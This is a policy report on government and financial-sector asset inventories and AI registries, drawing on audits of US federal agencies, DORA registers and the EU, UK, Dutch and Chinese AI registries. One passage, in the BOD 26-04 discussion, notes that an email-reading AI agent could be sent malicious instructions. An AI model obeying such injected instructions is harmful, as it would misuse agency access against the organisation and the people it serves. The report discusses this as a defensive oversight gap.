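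The model also holds only if assets appear independently of the search schedule. A scanner that runs on Sundays at noon will never find an agent that runs at two o'clock every morning. Many agents also run repeatedly, which gives the scanner more chances to find them. If an agent ran for ten minutes a day at random times, 52 weekly searches would have about a 30 per cent chance of finding it in a year. That is far higher than 0.1 per cent, but the searches would still miss most such agents.

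### What logs can recover

Logs record events as they happen, so they can reveal assets that are gone by the time a scan runs. An agent that ran for ten minutes on Tuesday will be gone when the scanner starts on Friday, but Tuesday's logs may show that it logged in and which database it opened. If the logs captured every run and the agency kept them until its next search, that search could find assets however briefly they ran.

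In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) told federal agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. The memo covers systems that outside companies run for an agency as well as the agency's own. The logs must help investigators determine which identity performed an operation, what data it touched, whether anyone's privileges changed, and when devices joined or left the network.

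The memo also sets inventory targets on a maturity scale. At the first level, a central inventory must include at least 70 per cent of the assets associated with a system. The next three levels require 80, 90 and 95 per cent, with daily updates. Agencies must reach the 80 per cent level within 180 days after CISA publishes a technical blueprint for logging, and the 90 per cent level within 320 days. These targets are much more concrete than HHS's "accurate and thorough", but an agency cannot be sure it has met them unless it knows how many assets it has.

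OMB replaced its 2021 logging rules partly because most agencies had found it impractical and too expensive to store vast amounts of data with no clear use. Logs can also attribute an AI agent's actions to the wrong party. If the agent runs under its builder's account, the record of a deleted file may name the builder and not show that software deleted it. The memo promises advice on using AI to analyse logs, but agencies can meet its minimum requirements without distinguishing AI agents from people.

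### Is the directive still in force?

BOD 23-01 appears to be still in force. In January 2026, CISA reviewed all its active directives and then closed ten, according to HSToday, but all ten were emergency directives, a separate category for urgent threats. In June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, which revoked two binding operational directives. Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, identifies them as BOD 19-02, on flaws in systems accessible from the internet, and BOD 22-01, on flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Neither dealt with the weekly search for assets.

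### What BOD 26-04 adds

The new directive mainly sets how quickly agencies must fix flaws, but it depends on a better inventory. Agencies must continuously identify and tag all their assets that can be reached from outside their networks, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. According to Tenable, the tags record each asset's organisation, environment, exposure and type. Agencies have 180 days to set this up, so the deadline is 7 December 2026.

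Agencies whose systems do not report to the CDM dashboard automatically must send CISA their exposure data every seven days in a machine-readable form, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reported that CISA had committed to publishing a standard schema within 60 days to make the tags comparable.

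The deadline for fixing a flaw depends on the asset's exposure tag, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control they would gain. If all four indicate high risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. Some lesser flaws can wait for the asset's next major upgrade. Tenable calculates that taking an asset off the public internet would move about 77 per cent of known flaws from the short deadlines to the group that can wait.

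An agency short of staff might therefore be tempted to tag an exposed machine as internal. CISA can partly check for this because it scans agencies from the outside, and CISA (2026) also requires agencies to attest to their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter. However, IANS Research reports that many agencies had blocked the addresses CISA scans from, and that the new directive orders them to remove those blocks immediately.

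BOD 26-04 also applies more broadly to the cloud. It covers federal information systems in third-party environments and makes the agency responsible for ensuring they meet the deadlines, which IANS Research considers unusually onerous. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, responded by telling cloud providers that monthly scans were no longer enough. Providers must follow stricter rules from 7 December 2026 and will lose their certification if they still fail to comply after 7 March 2027. A certified AI service might therefore get faster repairs. But the tagging duty applies only to assets the agency owns or manages, so it would not produce a list of the agency's deployments on that service.

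Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the directive overlooks what an intruder can reach from a compromised machine. BeyondTrust sells tools for controlling privileged access, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the criticism applies especially to AI agents. If an agent that reads an agency's incoming email has no public address, the agency would correctly tag it as unexposed. Yet anyone could email it malicious instructions, and none of the four tags records what it has permission to do.

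## Have mandated inventories been completed, and have they helped?

Since 2024, auditors have checked several mandatory inventories, mostly in the US government. Many agencies missed their deadlines, and some that produced a list left out required details or stopped updating it. It is much harder to tell whether inventories prevent breaches, because the auditors mainly measured compliance.

### Networked devices in federal agencies

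The clearest figures concern devices that sense or control physical equipment, such as building systems and laboratory instruments. In December 2023, OMB told 23 large civilian agencies to inventory theirs by 30 September 2024. The latest check on their progress is *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two years after the deadline, 15 of the 22 agencies GAO reviewed had an inventory, 11 were maintaining one, and 10 had recorded all the required information for each device, such as a description and the software version. Seven had done all three.

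Assuming the 15 agencies with inventories include all those that met the other two requirements, four were maintaining inventories that lacked some required information, three had complete entries but were not keeping them current, and one had neither complete entries nor a process for updating them. GAO reached its figures by comparing the agencies' work with OMB's requirements and interviewing officials. The figures therefore show which agencies had inventories with the required fields, and even the seven agencies that met all three requirements could have missed many devices.

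Progress was already slow in July 2024, less than three months before the deadline. Three of 23 agencies told GAO they had finished their inventories, and ten more expected to finish on time. Three others expected to finish in the 2025 fiscal year, six gave no date, and one said it had no devices to inventory (GAO, *Federal Actions Needed to Address Legislative Requirements*, 2024). If the 13 agencies that had finished or expected to finish on time all had inventories by the deadline, only two more agencies produced one in the following two years.

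The Treasury, one of the three agencies that had finished, reported that it had not identified any devices to list. OMB's definition might explain that, but the result is surprising because the department prints the country's banknotes and mints its coins. HHS wants every hospital in the country to keep an inventory, but it expected to finish its own up to a year late.

Agencies blamed technical problems, a lack of resources and competing priorities for the delays. The Department of Labor, for example, was building an automated tool to track its devices but first had to work out how to identify their attributes accurately. The three agencies that expected to finish in 2025 said they needed the time to make their inventories comprehensive. GAO also faults OMB for not having issued guidance for fiscal year 2026, which left agencies without a timetable or a clear reason to prioritize the work.

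GAO's 2024 review also shows that unchecked declarations can be wrong. The law bars agencies from using devices that would put them in breach of NIST's security guidelines unless the agency head grants a waiver. Six agencies reported granting waivers, and OMB passed on the figures without verifying them. When GAO followed up, officials at five of the six said they should not have reported any.

In January 2025, OMB issued new guidance requiring agencies to give it their waivers on request, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. By September 2026, no agency had reported a waiver. Seven agencies had no inventory and would have struggled to know whether their devices met the guidelines, so the lack of reported waivers may not mean that every device did.

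### Orders that CISA cannot enforce

Agencies have an even worse record with BOD 25-01, CISA's directive on cloud services. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) describes a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Of 102 agencies, 88 had not adopted all the mandatory security settings by the June 2025 deadline, and 78 still had not in February 2026. The inspector general described this as no improvement, although ten fewer agencies were failing.

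The measure is strict, since an agency that adopted every setting but one would count as failing. It covers settings, such as requiring a second form of identification at login, but does not show how many agencies identified their cloud tenants, which BOD 25-01 also requires. The results are therefore better evidence of how agencies respond to CISA's deadlines than of how well they keep inventories.

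The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time, even though the law requires them to comply. The same limit applies to BOD 23-01.

The federal figures could understate what an AI registry law would achieve in the private sector, because a regulator that can fine companies might get better results. But HHS can fine hospitals, and its audits still found that most neglected their risk analyses. Penalties probably have little effect without frequent inspections.

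### A search for banned equipment

An inventory is supposed to let an organisation answer urgent questions about what it has. GAO's *Selected Agencies Have Taken Steps to Address Risks of Equipment* (2026) offers a realistic test of whether inventories do this. A 2018 law bars US agencies from buying telecommunications and surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and Hikvision, and from their subsidiaries and affiliates. Agencies may keep equipment they bought before the ban, so they need to know where it is.

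GAO asked six departments to search for the five companies' equipment in late 2025. Each ran its search on a single day, by scanning its networks or checking its hardware inventory. Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury found none on their networks. The Department of Energy found one possible match. The Department of Defense found three devices, which it had already blocked from outside access, but its scan covered only the perimeter of its network.

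The inventories and scans were enough to answer GAO's question, and Homeland Security also found and removed software from the banned companies. But GAO's question was easier than complying with the law, which also covers the companies' subsidiaries and affiliates. GAO left these out because nobody publishes an authoritative list of them, and officials pointed out that any such list would soon go out of date as companies changed names or owners.

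The searches also had gaps. Most of the departments said their scans reached between 76 and 100 per cent of their network equipment. Scans could miss classified networks and devices that connect only occasionally. Three departments used banned equipment that was not connected to their networks, such as standalone cameras and mobile phones. Departments can find such equipment through purchase records and physical inspections, but the records may not show where it is now, and inspections take a lot of staff time.

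The most serious gap came from false labels. Aventura Technologies, an American company, sold Chinese surveillance equipment to the Treasury as its own. The Treasury learned this from a criminal investigation, and Aventura pleaded guilty in 2024. An inventory entry with Aventura in the manufacturer field would have matched the label and still been wrong. AI products could cause the same problem, because a vendor can sell a service under its own brand without telling customers whose model it runs on.

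The Department of Defense found much more in 2019 through a physical search, in which staff in many buildings visually inspected cameras and recorders. They found more than 300 devices from the five companies on the department's network. The count rose to about 1,500 when it included devices from affiliates and from companies that had admitted selling banned products. Only 17 of the department's 46 components took part, but officials estimated that these managed more than 75 per cent of the relevant space.

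The department judged that over 40 per cent of the networked devices from the five companies posed a high risk because they were in secure areas. Its offices discussed what to do in the spring of 2021, but could not agree and took no further action at the time. The search was good, but nobody used the resulting list of known risks for years. The search also found more than 1,000 devices that were not on the network. In August 2025, officials did not know whether those were still in use, though one thought the department had probably replaced most of them.

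### What is known about BOD 23-01

According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA BOD 23-01 transforms FCEB agencies*, CISA's yearly status reports on the directive must include performance indicators for asset discovery. None of these reports appears to be public. Agencies must also track their own coverage under the directive, but they do not routinely publish the figures.

Outsiders must therefore judge the directive mostly from reviews of CDM, the monitoring programme whose dashboards receive the results. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) draws on a survey of 23 civilian agencies and interviews with their officials.

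| What agencies reported about CDM | Agencies, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| It helped reduce their exposure to attack | 22 |
| It improved their response to incidents at least somewhat | 14 |
| They had trouble with data quality or with combining data | 20 |
| They had problems with hardware inventories, such as duplicated devices | 16 |
| They had trouble with the cost of running and maintaining it | 15 |
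| They had to correct data by hand for their yearly security reports | 7 |

Three of the seven agencies in the last row had to correct the data every time. The problems with hardware inventories matter most here, because duplicates can conceal missing devices. Suppose an agency has 1,000 laptops and its tools find 900 of them but count 100 of those twice. The dashboard will show 1,000 laptops, matching the purchase records, and coverage will appear complete. Five agencies also said CDM did not help them manage cloud assets at all.

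GAO concluded from these answers and the programme's documents that CDM was meeting its goals of reducing exposure and improving incident response. The people who run the programme broadly agreed that it reduced exposure, but they were giving opinions, and the agencies had reason to speak well of a system they are obliged to use. GAO did not compare breaches before and after CDM. CDM also began in 2012, ten years before BOD 23-01, and does much more than keep inventories, so its benefits cannot be credited to the directive. GAO had earlier put CDM's cost at about $10 billion through 2031.

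Inspectors general have found similar problems inside individual agencies. Two years after CISA issued the directive, the Commerce Department and CISA both told auditors that poor asset visibility was the biggest risk to the department's version of CDM, according to the Department of Commerce OIG's *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management* (2024). At the Environmental Protection Agency, auditors found no documented procedure for checking that the inventory of information systems was complete and accurate, MeriTalk reported in 2025. They also identified nearly $6 million in software licences that the agency might not be able to account for.

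CISA has even less visibility into building and industrial equipment. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, a group of security firms and infrastructure operators, wrote in October 2026 that CISA had no "holistic view" of such equipment in civilian agencies, even though BOD 23-01 covers some of it. In *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (2026), Starks reports that the coalition blames part of the problem on uncertainty over whether technology chiefs or facilities managers are responsible for the equipment. It wants CISA to make each agency name an officer to take charge. Some members would gain business from a new directive, but the coalition's account fits GAO's findings on device inventories.

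Coverage of the federal dashboard has also been incomplete. In mid-2023, 55 per cent of agencies were reporting to it automatically, up from 45 per cent a quarter earlier. Federal News Network reported that CISA expected to reach as much as 85 per cent but thought the figure "may never approach 100%", partly because it cannot change agencies' tools itself. MeriTalk's *CISA Beating Targets for Agency Automated CDM Reporting* lists other obstacles that CISA had named, including encryption, cloud computing and federal networks that were never designed for a single organisation to defend. These are percentages of agencies, so they would not show whether an agency that reported automatically was reporting all its machines.

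### Banks, insurers and their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. Firms must submit the register to their national regulator, which passes it to the European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and securities. This register resembles a record of model APIs more than a list of laptops does, because it shows which outside companies a firm depends on.

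In 2024 the authorities held a voluntary trial with nearly 1,000 firms. Only 6.5 per cent of the registers analysed passed all 116 data-quality checks, though half of the rest failed fewer than five. Missing mandatory information accounted for 86 per cent of the errors, according to Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach*. The law firm was fairly hopeful. The authorities had asked firms only for their best efforts, and an empty field is usually easier to correct than a wrong one.

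The authorities planned to apply the requirements more strictly to the official filings that followed. The registers were evidently good enough to help them identify technology suppliers that they considered critical to the EU's financial system and would oversee directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says that the authorities began this process by collecting data from firms' registers. The list they published in November 2025 named 19 companies, including large cloud providers, data-centre operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

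No single bank could have compiled that list, because a bank knows its own suppliers but not how many other banks rely on them. Errors also matter little for this task, because a cloud company that serves thousands of firms will be obviously important even if hundreds of them forget to list it. It would be much harder to use the same data to find every firm that uses a small supplier after that supplier is breached. Checks for missing fields would not help much, because they cannot detect a contract that a firm left out entirely.

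Section 500.13 of New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies (23 NYCRR Part 500) has required asset inventories since 1 November 2025. Companies must have written policies designed to produce a complete and accurate inventory. They must also track, where applicable, each asset's owner, location, sensitivity, support end date and how quickly it must be restored after a failure. None of these five fields records what the asset can access. Companies choose how often to update and validate the inventory, but must put the frequency in writing.

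A company's most senior executive and its head of security must certify each April that it materially complied with the rule in the previous year, or acknowledge that it did not. That gives two named people a reason to ask whether the inventory exists. The certificates due in April 2026 covered a year in which the inventory duty had applied for only two months, and no public audit seems to have tested the inventories behind them. The rule is therefore a useful example of how to write the duty, but there is little evidence yet on whether companies will fulfil it.

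### Do inventories reduce harm?

There seems to be no published study that isolates the effect of inventory quality on breaches or response times. The case that inventories reduce harm rests on a plausible mechanism, some favourable opinions and a few incidents.

It is hard to tell whether inventories reduce breaches, partly because an organisation with a good inventory is likely to have other advantages, such as more security staff, newer equipment and managers who care about security. If such organisations suffered fewer breaches, any of these could be the reason. A good inventory can also increase the number of breaches recorded, because it helps an organisation detect them. Suppose two hospitals each suffer ten intrusions in a year. The one with the better inventory monitors all its machines and detects nine, while the other monitors half and detects four.

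Most of these mandates also took effect on the same date for everyone they covered, which leaves no comparable group without the duty. DORA introduced the register together with new rules on contracts, testing and incident reporting, so a later fall in incidents could have several causes. The figures available so far provide only a baseline. Firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Almost a third involved third-party failures, according to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*. The register therefore addresses a real source of incidents, but nobody yet knows whether it reduces them.

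Broader measures of federal security are also of little use in judging whether the inventories have helped. The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024), by CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, reports that about 60 per cent of agencies had an effective security programme in each fiscal year from 2020 to 2023. BOD 23-01's searches became compulsory halfway through fiscal year 2023, too late to have had much influence on that year's figure.

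Response time would be easier to study than breaches. After an emergency search under BOD 23-01, CISA could compare how quickly agencies with better and worse coverage found and repaired the affected machines, controlling for size and budget. A regulator introducing an AI registry could learn more by enrolling organisations in stages, in random order, and running the same mock incident for those already registered and those still waiting.

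An inventory can also be accurate without leading to repairs. Between September and December 2022, the IRS had between 494 and 5,976 flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and that it had not repaired by the deadline, according to an audit reported by MeriTalk. Auditors found only 14 such flaws that the IRS was not tracking, so it knew about nearly all of them but failed to repair them in time. The Department of Defense's cameras are a similar case. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* calls visibility "not an end in itself" but a necessary step towards updates and repairs.

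### The case for an incomplete inventory

Defenders of these mandates argue that an imperfect inventory is much better than none. CISA's best example comes from 2023, when criminals exploited an unknown flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, and hit several federal agencies, among other victims. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, said that a couple of years earlier his staff would have had to ask agencies where they used MOVEit and wait for spreadsheets. Instead, he said, they could use the federal dashboard to see which agencies had out-of-date copies and press them to update. CISA officials said the attacks had no significant impact on federal data or systems, Federal News Network reported.

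Goldstein exaggerated when he said that CISA could see every asset on every civilian network, because 45 per cent of agencies were not yet reporting automatically. He also did not say how much time the dashboard saved, and the agencies might have escaped serious damage without it. Still, looking up most of the affected machines was probably faster than writing to every agency.

How much an incomplete inventory helps depends on the kind of harm. Suppose an agency's inventory lists 80 per cent of its servers, and ten of its servers have a dangerous flaw. The agency can probably repair about eight of them the same day. If an intruder can steal only the files on the server he enters, those repairs prevent most of the damage. If any one server gives him access to the whole network, the agency needs to find all ten. If each server independently has an 80 per cent chance of being listed, the probability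 that all ten are listed is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. In practice, the unlisted servers may also be the most dangerous, because nobody updates servers they have forgotten.

The same reasoning applies to AI deployments. A registry listing 80 per cent of a company's deployments would let staff deal quickly with most of the affected ones when a supplier withdraws a faulty model. It would be less useful for confirming that no agent could still make payments with a stolen credential.

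A mandate also gives auditors something definite to check. Before OMB set its deadline, few people outside the agencies could have known how many lacked a list of their networked devices. GAO can now count those agencies, and the number with an inventory has risen from three to 15 since July 2024. Some of that increase would have happened without the audits, since ten agencies had already promised to finish. The audits more clearly led to the correction of the waiver reports, because the mistakes came to light only when GAO asked about them.

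## What do existing AI registries record, and what do they leave out?

Governments in the US, Europe and China run registries of AI systems or have passed laws to create them. Most grew out of concerns about fairness, public trust or online content, and none began as a security inventory. They differ in what counts as one entry, who declares it, whether anyone searches for undeclared systems, and whether an entry lists the data, tools and model APIs that the system can access.

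The US federal inventories offer the most evidence, because agencies have published them for several years and auditors have checked them.

### What US agencies must report

In December 2020, President Trump signed the executive order that first required agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. OMB set the current requirements in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out what agencies must submit each year.

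Each entry is a "use case", which OMB defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. This is close to a deployment, but it also includes systems an agency is still building or has retired since the last inventory. AI embedded in other software counts, as does AI a contractor runs for the agency. An agency that is unsure whether to report a use case should include it.

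The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. They also leave out basic and applied research, unless it aims to produce an application for the agency, already influences decisions about individuals, or has approval to move into operations.

The form has 23 fields that could apply to any use case. They cover the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, its start date, the vendor, the data used to train or test it, and whether it involves personal information. Agencies must fill in nine more fields, on matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals, for deployed "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

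No field records which tools, databases or model APIs a system can reach, or what it has permission to do there. An agency might correctly name a chatbot's vendor without recording whose model it runs on. For a security team, the most useful field records whether the use case has an authorisation to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal decision to let a computer system run. If it does, the agency names the authorised system, and staff could look up its security file.

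OMB also collects a contact email address for each entry. In the published version, an agency may replace it with a general enquiries address and delete the entry's ID number.

### One line for thousands of users

OMB considers it impractical to report every instance of commercial AI separately, so agencies can report 20 common uses collectively. If many offices use AI to transcribe meetings, the agency can certify that it uses AI for this purpose. The list also includes drafting documents, booking travel and unlocking phones.

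Some other uses on OMB's list need much more access. An AI tool that sorts incoming email may be able to read every message, and one that manages security controls may be able to change them. The list groups uses by how common they are, but a common use can involve dangerous permissions. Agencies must still report each high-impact use individually, but whether a use is high-impact depends on how the AI affects people, so a tool with wide access to an agency's systems might not qualify.

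Collective reporting also makes the totals hard to interpret, because a chatbot with 10,000 users could take up a line or two in an inventory while a pilot with five users gets a full entry. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

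The 2025 inventories contain 3,611 use cases, of which agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). It reports growth of 105 per cent, whereas FedScoop reports nearly 70 per cent, because the two start from different totals for 2024. Several agencies missed that year's deadline, and the total rose from about 1,700 to 2,133 in a later version of the data, according to FedScoop.

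Even the lower growth rate overstates the spread of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects it had previously left out. NASA's increase of 407 makes up more than a quarter of the 1,478 uses added since the corrected 2024 total.

### What agencies hold back or reclassify

OMB lets agencies withhold a use case from the public if disclosure would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency. The Justice Department acknowledges that its public inventory is incomplete because of legal restrictions on sharing information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. FedScoop found that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, appeared in the department's 2023 inventory but not the 2024 one. Readers cannot tell from the 2024 inventory whether the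 FBI stopped using it.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases between 2024 and 2025. Of those that agencies had previously classed as affecting people's rights or safety, 175 became high-impact under the new rules and 32 lost any such label. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

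Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this test is hard to apply because AI often informs a human who makes the final decision. She said it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the process at all. The classification determines how much an agency has to disclose, but Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information.

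### What auditors found

The first broad audit was GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which covered 23 civilian agencies. Twenty had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three had reported none. Only five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate data, including two that listed systems the agencies later decided were not AI. OMB has since rewritten its instructions, so these results are mostly of historical interest, but later audits of individual agencies found similar problems.

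The most detailed review is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), which examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI use cases in June 2025, and 62 of the entries had at least one defect. More than a quarter of the 126 entries had no expected benefit listed, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development.

Entries also arrived late. In November 2022 the IRS began work on a system to identify employees who might be insider threats, but the system did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Forty-three use cases that started before August 2022, when the IRS first published a list, were missing from the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Officials blamed changing definitions and the time it took to explain the requirements to staff.

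Some systems were missing from the inventory altogether. IRS criminal investigators had several AI tools that gathered online information to help build cases, and their managers had not realised that the inventory covered tools supplied by contractors. The IRS also used the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, but the officials in charge of the contract did not know that ID.me was using AI, so they could not have declared it.

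GAO suggested searching the IRS's contracts for signs of AI. Procurement officials objected that a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology, but an official who had tested keyword searches considered them feasible. The IRS had also bought contract-management software with an AI feature for searching the full text of its contracts. It listed the software in its AI inventory but, as of May 2025, had no plans to use it to look for missing entries.

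GAO and the IRS disagreed about what should count as one entry. The IRS had combined a tool that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code, because programmers used both in the same work. GAO wanted two entries because the tools operate independently and carry different risks. They also disagreed about a system that was first used to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other units now used it to choose returns for audit based on the risk of noncompliance. The IRS considered the goals similar and kept a single entry. GAO replied that separate entries would let the IRS assess the risks of each use, since the programmes affect different groups of taxpayers.

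The IRS suspended its quality reviews of entries in early 2025 after losing staff. Officials then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because they preferred a partial entry to none. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to know which systems exist, but a partial entry is less useful to an investigator who needs to know what a system does.

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) relied on a yearly request for staff to report their own AI systems. The department's inspector general concluded in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) that nobody could verify whether the resulting list of 82 operational uses was complete. The inspector general did not search for missing systems, so it is unknown how many the list omits. The report still rates the department as compliant with the requirement to publish an inventory, presumably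 because the department had published the list.

USDA's AI inventory was also poorly connected to its security records. Of the 82 uses, 73 had no ATO before they began operating, and the department's tool for tracking security documents did not list them. OMB's form links an AI use to its security file, but for these 73 uses the link did not lead to one.

USDA agreed to introduce a checklist for every technology purchase to confirm that staff had entered any AI in the inventory. The checklist should catch AI that the department knowingly buys, but it would miss a free chatbot that an employee opens in a browser, and it could miss an AI feature that a supplier adds to existing software.

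The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the original executive order. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on small-business programmes, says officials could not establish why earlier inventories had never appeared and cited poor documentation and staff turnover. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the SBA's inspector general found the agency had not listed a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers argued that the pilot was not high-impact, but OMB requires agencies to list pilots whatever their impact. Federal contract records from January show a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir for a fraud-prevention pilot, possibly the same one, so a search of purchasing records might have found it.

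All of these agencies relied on self-reporting to fill their inventories. Auditors found some missing systems by reading documents and interviewing officials, but no agency appears to have checked its list systematically against network traffic or account records.

### The EU database

Article 71 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to set up and maintain a database of high-risk AI systems, and Article 49 determines who must register. The database covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, does not have to be included.

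Under the EU AI Act, the main registry entry describes a system and is filed by its provider. A provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the Act, also includes an organisation that develops a system for its own use. A second kind of entry describes a deployment, but only public authorities and those acting for them have to file one.

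Suppose a company sells a recruitment system to 300 private employers and two city councils. The company would register the system once, and each council would register its own use. The 300 private employers would not appear in the registry. If one of them built its own recruitment system, it would have to register as the provider.

Annex VIII of the EU AI Act requires a provider to enter its contact details, the system's name, intended purpose and status, the countries where it is available, and a short description of its inputs and operating logic. The provider also uploads the instructions for use and a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. A public authority enters its own contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and, where one is required, its data protection impact assessment. Neither has to list the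 databases, tools or model APIs that a particular deployment connects to.

The public will not see entries for certain biometric systems or for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control. These go into a secure section that only the Commission and designated national authorities can access. Systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

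If public authorities find that a high-risk system they plan to use is not in the database, the Act requires them not to use it and to tell the supplier. This would pressure companies that sell to governments to register their systems, but it would not reveal a system that a private company built for its own use.

Providers also have to register some systems that they do not consider high-risk. An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but Article 49(2) still requires its provider to register it and explain why it is exempt. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty in a package of simplifications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Sixty organisations, public bodies and individuals signed a letter against the change.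 In *AI Omnibus*, EDRi, a digital-rights network that signed the letter, calls the duty one of the Act's most important transparency safeguards.

The opponents largely won, since the compromise that Parliament and the Council reached in May 2026 kept a duty to register (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*), although the final law streamlines the process to reduce costs. These entries should help regulators by giving them a list of doubtful exemptions to check. But a provider that wrongly believes its system falls outside Annex III altogether will not register it under either version.

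The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Registration depends on those rules to define which systems are high-risk, so there will be little evidence about the database's accuracy before 2028. Many older systems may remain unregistered for longer, because the Act gives systems already on the market a grace period unless their design changes significantly.

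### The UK, the Netherlands and China

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body writes one record for each algorithmic tool it uses that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January. The template has fields for a senior responsible owner, the suppliers, the models, the system's architecture and its data sources.

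The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022 and grew to roughly a thousand entries by 2025. It includes simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI, and government bodies write their own entries. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or were testing. They reported 433, and only about 5 per cent of these were in the register.

That survey is a rare measurement of a registry's coverage. It compares what organisations registered with what they told the Court, so true coverage could be even lower if they also forgot systems when they answered. But the register was not compulsory at the time, and the government had given priority to high-risk algorithms, so the result is weak evidence of how well a legal duty would work.

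China requires companies to file algorithms and generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Each entry covers one service or algorithm offered to the public, and its provider submits the information. Officials also test generative AI services before accepting the filing, which is a stronger check than the Western registries have, but they test only services that providers have declared. A company that uses AI only for its own work does not have to file.

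By the end of 2024, China's internet regulator had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services. That year, local regulators also registered 105 applications under a simpler procedure for products that use an already filed model, usually through an API. Each application must display the model's name and filing number, so anyone can see which model it depends on.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers of the most advanced models to register with the state. Its registry will therefore list companies rather than deployments.

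### Do any of them record connections?

| Registry | One entry | Who declares it | Search for undeclared systems | Connections recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | A high-risk system, or a public authority's use of one | The provider, or the public authority | No routine search | A short description of inputs |
| US federal inventories | A use case, or one line for a common commercial use | The agency | No routine search; auditors have found omissions | The vendor and the name of any authorised system |
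| UK transparency records | An algorithmic tool | The public body using it | No routine search | Models, architecture and data sources, in prose |
| Dutch algorithm register | An algorithm | The government body using it | No routine search; one survey measured coverage | Data used, data sources and supplier |
| Chinese filings | A public service or algorithm | The provider | No routine search known; officials test declared generative services | The filed model behind an application |
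| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer | The developer | Not applicable to deployments | None |

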